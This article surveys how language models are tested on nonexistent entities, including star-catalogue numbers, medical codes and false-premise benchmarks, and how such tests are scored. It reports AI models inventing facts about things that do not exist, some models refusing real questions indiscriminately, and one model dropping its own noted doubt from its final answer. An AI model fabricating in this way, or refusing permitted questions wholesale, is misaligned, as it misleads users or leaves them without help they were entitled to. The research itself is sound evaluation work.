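# Testing how language models handle nonexistent entities with scientific and legal registries

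## How a registry can show that something does not exist

A language model can describe a star, a gene or a court case that does not exist as fluently as it describes a real one. Researchers call this hallucination. To test for it, they need questions about things that certainly do not exist. These are hard to find, because even an invented bookstore may share its name with a real one. Researchers can avoid this problem by using official registries, because the body that runs a registry has a record of every name or number it has issued.

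Suppose someone asks a model for the spectral type (a class based on features of a star's light) of the star HD 400000. The number has the right six-digit form, but no star has it, because the Henry Draper Catalogue (HD), a Harvard survey from the first half of the twentieth century, ends at 359083. The Meudon Hipparcos Input Catalogue Team's *Field 14* (1994) gives the three blocks in which the numbers were published as 1 to 225300, 225301 to 272150 and 272151 to 359083. The star counts agree with those ranges. Cannon and Pickering's *Henry Draper Catalogue and Extension* (1989), the machine-readable edition of the first two blocks, contains 272,150 stars. HEASARC's *HDEC*, a NASA archive's version of the last block, contains 86,933, exactly as many as there are numbers in that block.

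A model asked about HD 400000 can respond in three ways. It can invent details, such as calling it a yellow star of type G2. It can say that it has no information about the star. Or it can say that the catalog has no such entry, since the numbers stop at 359083.

"I have no information" and "there is no such entry" both spare the user a fabricated answer, but the second reply is more useful. A model could just as well give the first reply about HD 300000, an obscure star inside the last block that any astronomer can look up, so the user cannot tell whether to try a better source or check the number for a typing error. A correct denial tells the user that the entry does not exist. But a denial can also be false, and a model that denies HD 300000 exists misleads the user. A tester can mark a denial right or wrong by checking the registry, but there is no comparable list of what a model knows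 for checking an admission of ignorance.

Researchers call any reply that declines to give the requested information an abstention, whatever the reason. The term therefore covers replies in which a model says it doesn't know and replies in which it says the thing doesn't exist. In *PhantomBench*, a benchmark of more than 60,000 invented terms and names, Jung and Gonen (2026) found that in some abstentions the model declined to give a date or place but still treated the invented thing as real. Of 64 abstentions they inspected by hand, 23 made specific factual claims about related matters, and 11 of those 23 contained something false or invented.

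### When absence proves nonexistence

A registry is a list kept by a recognized authority that issues names or numbers and records what each one refers to. An entry's identifier is its name, symbol or code.

In database theory, the closed-world assumption is the rule that anything missing from a list does not exist. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, illustrated it with an airline database that states every flight and the cities it connects. Someone who finds no entry linking Vancouver and Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103 concludes that the flight does not connect them, so the database does not need to store the flights that do not run. Reiter noted that this inference presumes total knowledge of the domain. Where the list may have gaps, the safer rule is the open-world assumption, under which a missing entry leaves the question open.

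Reiter later split the idea into two assumptions. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981), the closed-world assumption concerns facts, while a separate "domain closure assumption" holds that the database includes every individual that exists. A test of existence relies mainly on domain closure. One label can cover both here, because "there is a star numbered HD 400000" is itself a fact missing from the list.

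The assumption that anything missing from a record is untrue is safer for some records than for others. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives student enrollment as a sound case. A person becomes a student by formally enrolling, so, clerical errors aside, every student is on the roll. The assumption is least safe for large knowledge bases compiled from the web, where a physicist not listed as a Nobel laureate may still have won the prize.

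A number is an HD number only because the Harvard astronomers assigned it, so the list of HD numbers is complete by definition. SIMBAD, a database run by a data center in Strasbourg, instead collects objects that astronomers have reported. *The SIMBAD astronomical database*, by Wenger, Ochsenbein and colleagues, explains that SIMBAD's staff scan about 100 journals and take in selected catalogs. A faint star that nobody has written about will not be there. SIMBAD also deliberately leaves out the Sun and the bodies of the solar system, so Jupiter's absence from it is not evidence that Jupiter doesn't exist. Many objects have more than one name (in November 1999 SIMBAD held 7.5 million names for 2.7 million objects), so a tester who searches a list for one name can easily miss an object listed under another.

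Jung and Gonen also rely on a collected list. They count a term as nonexistent if it never occurs in a text collection of more than three billion documents.

Many databases mix the two principles, and a tester need not treat the whole of one alike. Razniewski and colleagues make the point with a small equation. Let K be the list at hand, Kⁱ an ideal list of everything true in the domain, and σ a condition that selects some part of either. The list is complete for σ when

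σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ),

and within that part a missing entry means "no". Outside it, a missing entry means "unknown". A tester could therefore treat the HD numbers as closed and leave open which of those stars have planets. The condition has to be crisp for this to work. "Mountains above 1,000 meters in a given country" will do, but "scientists" will not, because people disagree about whether everyone with a doctorate counts.

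Even a complete registry supports only a narrow conclusion. The HD numbers end before 400000, which proves that no star has the name HD 400000, but not that any patch of sky is empty.

### Six statuses of a queried identifier

"Not a valid entry" can mean several things, and a model should answer differently for each. The examples in the table are real except for the merged pair and the speck on the plate, which are invented.

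| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | The string breaks the registry's format rules, so no authority could issue it | A medical code whose last digit fails a built-in arithmetic check |
| Well formed but never issued | The string obeys the rules, but no entry has it | HD 400000 |
| Withdrawn | The authority issued it and later retired it | A medical code that the current edition marks as inactive |
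| Merged | The entry turned out to duplicate another, which replaced it | Gene 204 proves to be the same as gene 118, and a search for 204 now leads to 118 |
| Issued, with no real object behind it | The entry exists, but rests on a mistake | A star number for a speck on a photographic plate |
| Real but unlisted | The object exists, but the list lacks it | The Sun, in SIMBAD |

The medical codes come from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries, and compared the results with the March 2025 US edition. Nearly all the nonexistent codes were malformed. When GPT-5.2 was given the exact phrases to code, 38.2% of its distinct codes were absent from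 the edition. Codes that broke the format rules, mostly through a wrong check digit, made up 36.9% of the distinct codes, and well-formed but nonexistent codes made up about 1.3%. Another 4.3% were real but inactive.

These are errors in codes that the models wrote themselves. A tester who picks the codes can choose their status, and malformed ones make weak test items because a few lines of software can reject a bad check digit without any knowledge of medicine. A well-formed identifier that was never issued can't be rejected this way, although a model that has learned where the numbering ends can still reject HD 400000 as too high.

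An entity's status also depends on the registry and the edition. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with 787-2, which is a valid code for a blood measurement in LOINC, a separate vocabulary, but is invalid in SNOMED CT. Claude Opus 4.6 included codes from extensions belonging to Britain's National Health Service and to Kaiser Permanente, an American health company. These codes are valid where those organizations use them, but a tester who has downloaded a different edition may not find them. Anyone who reports that an entity does not exist therefore needs to name the registry and give a date.

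Malformed and never-issued identifiers are the clear cases, because no record matches them. Withdrawn and merged identifiers do have records, so a model that reports what a retired code used to mean has not invented anything, although it ought to mention the retirement. Some catalog entries have no real object behind them, and a model that repeats these entries faithfully will be wrong about the sky. Such entries can be hard to spot. HEASARC flags some stars in the last HD block that compilers could not match with any of the position catalogs they tried, but the flag alone is not enough to tell whether the position is poor or the star never existed. Real objects missing from the registry do the most damage to a test, because the tester marks a correct answer as a hallucination.

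### Two ways to ask

"Is there a star called HD 400000?" is an existence question. "What is the spectral type of HD 400000?" is a presupposing question, because it assumes that the star exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both names and definite descriptions ("the Prime Minister of...") among the expressions that carry a presupposition of existence. Any direct answer to the presupposing question, such as G2 or K5, implies that the star is real, so to answer well, the model has to reject the question's assumption.

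Models generally fail to abstain more often when asked what an invented thing means or refers to than when asked whether it exists. When Jung and Gonen ran six small open models on their full benchmark, the models failed on 16.2% of existence questions and 33.4% of questions about meaning or reference. In a smaller set of invented terms, GPT-OSS-20B, at its low reasoning setting, failed on 4.1% of existence questions and 72.7% of questions about a place. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on 6.3% of existence questions and 41.6% of questions about meaning.

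Presupposition explains only part of these failures. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 14.3% of existence questions about the same terms but on under 1% of questions about dates. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about a date or place requires a specific answer, while a question about meaning allows many plausible ones. The score therefore depends on which property is tested, and a test made up only of date questions would overstate how well some models perform.

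Both forms of question are worth asking about the same identifier. If a model says that HD 400000 does not exist when asked directly, but gives its spectral type in a fresh conversation, lack of information alone cannot explain the invented answer. The question that assumes the star exists is also closer to ordinary use, since a person who has miscopied a star number has no reason to ask whether the star exists. Asking whether it exists hints at doubt, and a model that always said "no" would be right about every invented identifier, so the same test needs real identifiers to detect such a model.

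### Three measures

The false acceptance rate is the share of questions about nonexistent entities that the model answers as if the entity were real. The false rejection rate is the share of questions about real entities for which the model denies or doubts that the entity exists. Selectivity is the acceptance rate on real entities minus the false acceptance rate, so it is zero for a model that accepts real and nonexistent entities at the same rate.

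The made-up counts below show why a test needs more than the false acceptance rate. Each imaginary model gets 100 questions about nonexistent stars and 100 about real ones.

| Imaginary model | Nonexistent stars answered as real | Real stars answered as real | Real stars denied or doubted | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
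| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Denies everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Tells most apart | 20 | 85 | 5 | 20% | 5% | 65 points |

The model that refuses everything gives the same reply 200 times: "I cannot help with star catalogs." It never accepts a nonexistent star, so its false acceptance rate is perfect. It never doubts a real one either, so even its false rejection rate is perfect. Selectivity exposes it, because 0% minus 0% is zero. The model that tells most stars apart looks worse on both error rates and is the only one of the four that is any use. (On the real stars it accepts 85 and doubts 5; in the other 10 cases it declines without casting doubt on the star.)

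Some models do refuse in this way. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) tested 13 models on invented animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, among other things. Google's Gemma models declined to discuss the invented medicines, but they also declined to discuss real ones, so their refusals are not evidence that they could tell the two apart.

The same benchmark contains a milder version of the pattern in two models from 2024. Llama-3.1-405B had an average false acceptance rate of 6.9%, against 42.3% for GPT-4o, but it also declined to answer 56.8% of answerable questions drawn from Wikipedia, against 4.1% for GPT-4o. Its frequent refusals make its low false acceptance rate less impressive. The figures can't be combined into a selectivity score, however, because the real and invented items came from different kinds of question, and Bang and colleagues counted every refusal for lack of knowledge,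 whether or not the reply doubted that the thing existed.

Two models can have the same selectivity but a quite different balance of errors. A model that answered 5 nonexistent and 70 real stars as real would also score 65 points, so the separate rates should be reported alongside selectivity. With only 100 questions a side, small differences would mean little. Selectivity also doesn't measure accuracy, because a model that gives the wrong spectral type for a real star has still treated the star as real.

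The choice of real entities also matters. When Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rates for invented things correlated strongly with those for rare real things (0.78) and only weakly with those for common ones (0.31). A model may be reacting to unfamiliarity more than to nonexistence. If all the real stars in a test were famous, such a model could score high on selectivity without being able to tell an unissued number from an obscure one. HD 300000, which is real but obscure, is therefore a fairer comparison for the unissued HD 400000 than a famous star would be.

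## Benchmarks of questions with false premises

A question about the spectral type of HD 400000 is a false-premise question, meaning that it rests on a false assumption. In 2022 and 2023, researchers built three collections of such questions that later studies reuse.

*CREPE* (2022), by Yu, Min and colleagues, uses mistakes that people really make. Its 8,466 questions come from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter contain a false presupposition. An example is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" Current isn't stored in them; the grid balances supply and demand. To label each question, two annotators judged whether the reply with the most votes exposed a false presupposition, and a third settled disagreements.

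For *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked twenty people to write questions containing obvious mistakes. The resulting dataset, FalseQA, has 2,365 questions, such as "List a software that is developed by Edison." The writers explained each mistake and then changed as few words as possible to make the premise true, in this case by replacing Edison with Bill Gates. They relied on their general knowledge to decide what was false.

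The third set, FreshQA, tests knowledge that changes over time. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) collected 600 questions from researchers and freelancers, 150 of them with false premises. One example is "In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open?" Djokovic was not allowed to play in that tournament. The question writers explained each flaw and linked to a reputable website, and the research team reviewed every question by hand. In April 2023, GPT-4 pointed out the false premise in 66.9% of cases. Under a stricter rule that gave no credit to replies with any false or outdated statement, ChatGPT did best, with 42.7%. The older models T5 and PaLM scored between 0% and 1.6%.

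### False claims about real things

The question about Djokovic and the Australian Open connects a real person and a real tournament in a way that never happened. A model trained on text about his exclusion from the tournament can correct the mistake. There is no similar text for HD 400000, because hardly anyone has a reason to write that a particular number is unused, so the model needs information about where the catalog ends.

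Most items in these sets resemble the Djokovic question. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) describes the false premises of FalseQA as nonexistent relations between known entities. Hu and colleagues count 11.3% of the questions as concerning something that cannot exist, such as a human's wings. These things are absurd, but a test of star numbers needs things that could easily have existed. The questions most similar to one about HD 400000 ask for an item past the end of a list, such as "What is the 50th largest province in China?" They make up 4.6% of the set, or about 110 questions.

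Yu and colleagues sorted a random sample of 50 false presuppositions from CREPE and found that three of them, or 6%, concerned existence. One person asked what uses the 70 gigabytes that seem to be missing from a one-terabyte disk. That hidden space doesn't exist, and the discrepancy comes from two ways of counting bytes. The sample is too small to give a precise share, but such questions are clearly a small minority.

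FreshQA also includes questions with false premises. One is about the text of Donald Trump's first tweet in 2022 after Elon Musk lifted his ban, although Trump posted none that year. The question identifies the nonexistent tweet by a description rather than by a name or number that an authority could have issued.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, is the largest test to reuse these collections. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. They cover six situations: false premises, unknown answers, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing details and unclear requests. The false-premise questions come only from FalseQA, (QA)², and parts of two broader collections, CoCoNot and Known Unknown Questions. *AbstentionBench* also includes FreshQA, but uses it to test whether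 models notice that an answer may have changed since their training.

Most of the datasets also contain questions that a model should answer. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, read each reply and decided whether it was an abstention. It was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had labeled. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained. If a model is asked whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, it gets the same credit for replying that leopards don't have wings as for refusing to help without giving a reason. Recall therefore doesn't measure how often a model recognized the false premise.

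The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025. The best average recall was 71%, for Qwen2.5 32B, with GPT-4o at 69%. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 reached 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. On the false-premise questions alone, the 8-billion version scored 53%. In one blatant failure, OLMo 7B was asked when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and replied that Orwell began in 1938 and finished in 1939.

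Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made them worse at noticing unanswerable questions, though they had expected it might help. The table compares models' results before and after such training, averaged over all the datasets. The last two rows isolate the final stage of training for Tülu 3, an open family of models. In that stage, the developers rewarded the model for answers that software could check, mostly in mathematics.

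| Before | After | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | s1.1 32B | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |
| Tülu 3 8B without the final stage | Tülu 3 8B | 74% → 75% | 53% → 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B without the final stage | Tülu 3 70B | 79% → 79% | 67% → 66% |

The paper's headline average drop of 24% matches the mean of the 20-point and 28-point falls in the first two rows. Those falls are large, and both models got worse on every dataset. Rewards for checkable answers are harder to blame, since the Tülu scores fell only one or two points at that stage. Not every reasoning model did badly. OpenAI's o1 averaged 66%, close to GPT-4o, and beat GPT-4o on (QA)² and on CoCoNot's false-premise questions. So the evidence that reasoning training harms abstention is strong for two models but much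 weaker for false premises in general.

The reasoning often included doubts that were left out of the final answer. The researchers gave s1.1 a multiple-choice problem about a sliding ladder after deleting details needed to solve it. In its reasoning, the model identified the ladder's length as missing, tried several lengths to see if any fitted the options, and then chose option B without a caveat. A standing instruction that described when not to answer was simpler than more thinking and worked better, raising recall without much increase in needless abstention.

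### Tests since AbstentionBench

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gave models a passage and a question, one of which had been altered so that no reliable answer was possible. A false premise, such as a question about a company's nonexistent "Mars division", was one of six kinds of alteration. The model had to refuse and give the right reason, a stricter rule than AbstentionBench's. Of more than 30 models, Claude 4 Sonnet did best with single passages, refusing correctly 73.0% of the time across all six kinds. With several documents, the best score was 47.4%, from DeepSeek-R1. Extra reasoning didn't help here, but it did no clear harm. With single passages, GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

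RefusalBench needs no outside authority because the passage determines what is true. *NeoQA* (2025) goes further by inventing the news events, so a premise is false whenever it contradicts the invented story. This gives clean labels, but the model only has to compare a question with a text in front of it, not judge what exists in the world. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) built a false-premise test for models that handle images as well as text, and found that these models struggle too.

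*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a small language model that runs on the user's device. The model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, including some about properties of nonexistent entities. Comparable small models from the Gemma and Llama families did so about 26% and 13% of the time. The audited model was not cautious in general, since it declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. The auditors attributed the invented answers to its failure to recognize questions it should not answer.

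*RPCBench* (2026) tests newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on recommendation requests that contain flawed premises. It checks those premises against a fixed snapshot of data. If a request depends on information outside the snapshot, the benchmark classes the premise as unsupported rather than false.

### Why models accept a false premise

Models sometimes accept a false premise that they reject when asked about it directly. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3 and three other large models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. GPT-3 said they were, and the others also answered as if tiger eggs existed. Yet all four answered correctly when asked whether tigers lay eggs. Jung and Gonen tested invented terms and found a similar gap between questions about whether a term exists and questions about what it means. Hu and colleagues think models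 accept false premises because these are rare in ordinary writing, so training data contains few examples of anyone rejecting one. Training results support this explanation, since models with more than a billion parameters could tell false-premise questions from sound ones with over 70% accuracy after training on 256 false-premise questions.

Asking a model whether a question is sound works less well when the false premise is less obvious. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models on the Reddit questions in CREPE and found that they answered the flawed questions as fluently as the sound ones. It then asked five models directly whether each question was sound. Four separated the two groups with scores of 0.64 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, and the fifth did worse than chance. The models' internal signals separated the questions better than anything the models wrote. *Answering the Unanswerable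 Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar result for reasoning models, whose internal signals indicate that a problem has no solution but which often answer anyway.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such an internal signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. As a model processes text, it represents each piece of a word as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder breaks this list into a sum of a few patterns, called latents, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Some latents correspond to ideas a person can recognize.

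The researchers first needed names that the model knew and names that it didn't. They took basketball players, movies, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the model for facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest. Then they recorded which latents were active at the end of each name and scored every latent by

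s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active).

A high score marks a latent for known names, and reversing the subtraction finds latents for unknown ones. To find a signal that was not specific to one subject, such as basketball, the researchers picked the latent whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest. The best latents were in the model's middle layers. The "known" latent responded to Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" latent responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

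A latent that merely accompanies unfamiliar names would not explain anything, so the next step was to interfere with it. The researchers took the version of the model trained for chat and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. While it processed each question, they added the latent's pattern to its internal numbers:

x_new = x + αd,

where x is the original list, d is the pattern and α sets the strength. Adding the "unknown" pattern made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every question. It could even make the model decline to answer about a famous player. Removing the pattern from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Adding the "known" pattern reduced them slightly, and in one case led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. Random latents served as a comparison. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma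 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The experiment also suggests that the signal works by reducing attention to the name. Certain components of the model, called attention heads, retrieve facts about a name and move them to the point where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and adding the "unknown" pattern reduced their attention even to known names.

The following year, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model declines to answer by default, and internal features that respond to familiar subjects switch this refusal off. When the model recognizes a name but has no facts about it, these features can still switch off the refusal, and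 the model then makes up a plausible answer. A later study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that role-play also has an influence, since having the model play a child strengthened an "I don't know" feature even when the model knew the answer.

Neither account describes a way to detect that an entity doesn't exist. Ferrando and colleagues called an entity "unknown" if the model failed to recall facts about it, and the "unknown" latents became more active on 283 real songs released after the models were trained. Such a signal would respond to HD 300000, which is real but obscure, much as it would to HD 400000, which was never issued. It might also fail on both if the familiar letters "HD" are enough to switch off a refusal. The experiments covered players, movies, cities and songs, so how these signals respond to catalog numbers is an open question.

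### Rewards for guessing

Training can also teach a model to answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Developers usually turn a raw model into an assistant by training it on sample answers, and some of those answers contain facts the model never learned. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the effect of removing those facts. They asked the raw model five questions about each factual claim in 3,468 sample answers, drew two replies to each question, and deleted the claims the model could not recall consistently.

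Two models were then asked for biographies of 500 people. The model trained on the original answers refused 4 times, and the one trained on the trimmed answers refused 252 times. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the first model's claims and 56.2% of the second's. All 500 people have Wikipedia pages, so the second model had become more careful about unfamiliar people but had not learned to recognize people who don't exist.

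Becker and colleagues link this to a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that common training and testing methods reward models for answering when uncertain and penalize them for admitting uncertainty. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model with a 20% chance of naming the right spectral type for an obscure star would score about 20 points on 100 such questions, while a model that always answered "I don't know" would score 0.

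If the test instead deducts c points for a wrong answer, a guess is worth

p − c(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a deduction of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a deduction of 3 points only if it is more than 75% sure. At 20%, even the smaller deduction turns each guess into an expected loss of 0.6 points.

This explains guesses about obscure real stars better than it explains invented facts about HD 400000. If a test contains only real stars, "there is no such star" is never the right answer, and a model loses no points by never learning to say it. Deducting points for wrong answers would push the model toward "I don't know", but to encourage correct denials, the test would also have to include nonexistent stars and give points for rejecting them. A deduction can discourage guessing only if the model can detect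 to some degree that it is guessing. On CREPE, Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.84, so it showed little doubt about the flawed questions and a penalty would do little to discourage guessing.

Scoring can also err in the other direction. Becker and colleagues used one measure that counts a refusal as fully supported by evidence. On the biographies, trimming the sample answers raised this score from 34.1 to 76.4, while the number of supported claims fell by about half. The researchers attribute the higher score to more cautious behavior, not to better knowledge at the same level of coverage.

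### Who decides that a premise is false

CREPE ultimately relies on a popular comment to judge a premise, and FalseQA relies on the person who wrote the question. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that whether a question presupposes something is "inherently debatable". *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reused 1,374 FalseQA questions, and its cleaning process found "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" listed twice, once as having a false premise and once as answerable. No outside record could settle which label was right, though one such conflict does not make a dataset unreliable.

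Some false premises also become true over time. Vu and colleagues point out that "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" would become an ordinary question if Musk married again. They update FreshQA regularly to account for such changes, so somebody has to keep checking the news. The keepers of a registry do part of this work already, because they have to record new entries.

These tests contain few specialist names or numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues classify all four of their false-premise sources as general knowledge, and the examples include Harry Potter, Netflix and Chinese provinces. A model could do well on them without deciding whether a gene symbol or a drug code is real.

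Suitable comparison questions are also scarce, and they matter because a model can learn to object too readily. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of presuppositions makes models worse at ordinary questions. Hu and colleagues avoided this by mixing ordinary questions into the training. Their model caught 86.7% of false premises and wrongly objected to only 1.4% of general questions. CREPE contains many sound questions, but they cover different subjects from the flawed ones. FalseQA pairs each flawed question with a sound one, but changing Edison to Bill Gates also replaces an inventor with a man famous for software, so a model could tell the questions apart by which name usually appears near the other words. Two six-digit star numbers, only one of them in the catalog, avoid this problem.

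## Benchmarks of invented names

An invented name is fit for a test only if nothing real already has it, so researchers must check the names they make. Four benchmarks published since 2023 take different approaches to this. For UnknownBench, the test set in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, researchers reviewed the names by hand. Bang and colleagues used lists and a search engine for HalluLens, and Jung and Gonen searched a huge collection of text for PhantomBench. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) came closest to using a registry in *Refusing the Impossible*, which includes requests for code that relies on software packages nobody has published.

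| Test | Source of the names | Check that they are unused | Real items for comparison | Judge of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnknownBench, concepts set | Fantasy name generator (2,078 questions) | Manual review | 2,072 questions | Keyword search |
| HalluLens, mixed names | Words swapped between entries in a list (8,000 names) | The same list | None | Llama 3.1 70B |
| HalluLens, written names | Three language models (1,950 names) | Web search | None | Llama 3.1 70B |
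| PhantomBench | Parts of real terms and names (62,411 names) | Exact search of 3.4 billion documents | About 2,200 rare and 2,000 common names | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| *Refusing the Impossible* | Written by hand (270 requests, only some with invented names) | Package registries, for packages | 91 requests | Claude Opus 4.6 |

### Names from generators, lists and models

UnknownBench's concepts set contains invented names for animals, countries, foods, medicines, sports and miscellaneous nouns. The researchers put each name into 10 to 15 question templates and used the same templates for real things, so "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" has a counterpart about France. Claude 2 listed iron powder and soybean powder among the ingredients of "Iron Soy Jelly", and ChatGPT identified the "Arachuito" as the Brazilian wandering spider.

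Reviewers can confirm manually that no country is called Eprurg, but they can't reliably do the same for an invented medicine, because no reviewer knows every medicine on sale. Comparing Eprurg with France is also an easy test, since a model can tell them apart by familiarity alone. The best-known result is that GPT-4 refused 65.1% of unanswerable questions and 12.1% of answerable ones. These rates cover all of UnknownBench, including FalseQA and a set of ordinary questions in which a made-up word replaces a noun, so they aren't rates for the invented concepts alone.

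Becker and colleagues have since run the concepts set on the small models they had trained with and without facts the raw model could not recall. Removing those facts raised the share of invented concepts that the model refused from 43.9% to 66.3%. Their precision figures imply that refusals of real concepts also rose, from about 12% to about 27%. The gap between the two refusal rates therefore widened by only about 8 percentage points, from 32 to 40, and most of the increase in refusals was indiscriminate.

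Bang and colleagues made most of their names by swapping words between entries in a list, then checking that the new combination was not in the same list. For animals, plants and bacteria, they used ITIS, a database with more than 145,000 records. For medicines, they used a list of 250,000 products from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle. An example prompt is "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica."

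That check can miss a real species that ITIS doesn't list. Biologists have described well over a million species, and a word like *lusitanica* ("Portuguese") recurs in the names of unrelated ones, so a new pairing of genus and species words could match a real name. This must be rare, though, and could not explain the high rates in the table below, which gives the percentage of invented names that each model treated as real.

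| Model | Medicines | Animals | Plants | Bacteria | Names written by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.2 | 10.9 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10.8 | 61.9 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 68.2 | 82.1 | 91.4 | 18.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 96.7 | 78.0 |

These models date from 2024, but the differences between columns matter more here than the levels. GPT-4o accepted about one in five invented medicines and nine in ten invented bacteria. A Latin name contains clues about the organism, because the first word gives its genus and the second often hints at a region or a feature. When asked about "Koponeniella brandegeei", a Claude model replied that it was a flowering plant native to Mexico and that this was about all it could confidently provide. Testing only medicines would have made GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet look much better than testing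 only bacteria.

The last column covers invented businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Two language models proposed names and a third combined them. Bang and colleagues rotated GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Nemo through these roles because models often identify names they generated as not real. They kept a name only if the search engine Brave found no match, though a small, real bookstore without a website would also pass that check.

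### How PhantomBench makes and checks its names

Jung and Gonen started from 17 collections of real terms and names, including medical vocabulary, science glossaries, legal terms, and the names of elections, festivals and battles. They treated general terms differently from names of particular things.

To make a term, a program first blended pairs of words. It split each word next to a common prefix or suffix and joined the start of one to the end of the other, so *enteric* and *macromolecule* produced "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term with words from a pool of real and blended ones, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". Many of the resulting terms, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", contain only real words.

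For names of particular things, the program looked for two- and three-word sequences that recur within a category, such as "Methods in" among conferences or "Battle for" among historical events. It then added a rarer, more distinctive word or phrase from the same category to each sequence, producing "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner".

The program produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for exact matches in Dolma, a public collection of web pages, books, academic papers and code for training language models, trying four ways of capitalizing each one. Dolma contained 31,001 of the candidates, or 28.3%, so recombining words without checking is risky. After removing these and thinning out overused patterns, they had 62,411 names: 36,901 terms and 25,510 names of particular things.

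Of the rejected candidates, 3,402 occurred in Dolma exactly once. A slightly different collection would have lacked some of them, and would presumably have contained some of the names that passed. Jung and Gonen tested for this with two further checks on a sample of 2,260 names. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash searched the web for each name and flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. In the other, the model suggested variants with the same meaning, and Dolma contained at least one variant for 156 names (6.9%). That is an upper limit, since 13 of the 42 flagged names that the researchers inspected had variants with a different meaning, as with "vibratory coefficients" and "vibration coefficients".

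Removing the flagged names changed no model's failure rate on any type of question by more than 1.2 points after the web check, or 1.7 points after the check for variants. The averages are therefore sound, but individual items are less certain. If 4.6% of the whole benchmark would be flagged, that is roughly 2,900 names, which have not been identified.

Names built from meaningful words pose a further difficulty that a number like HD 400000 does not, since the number has no meaning of its own to explain. PhantomBench includes the term "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, and drugs can cause dermatitis, an inflammation of the skin, so doctors would understand the phrase even if it had never appeared in print. A model that explains it as skin inflammation caused by levamisole fails the test unless it presents the explanation as a guess.

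Two people rated a sample of PhantomBench's names for specificity on a five-point scale. The invented names of events, places and works scored 2.6, against 3.6 for rare real ones, so they sounded more like general descriptions. There was no significant difference for terms.

### Which questions models fail

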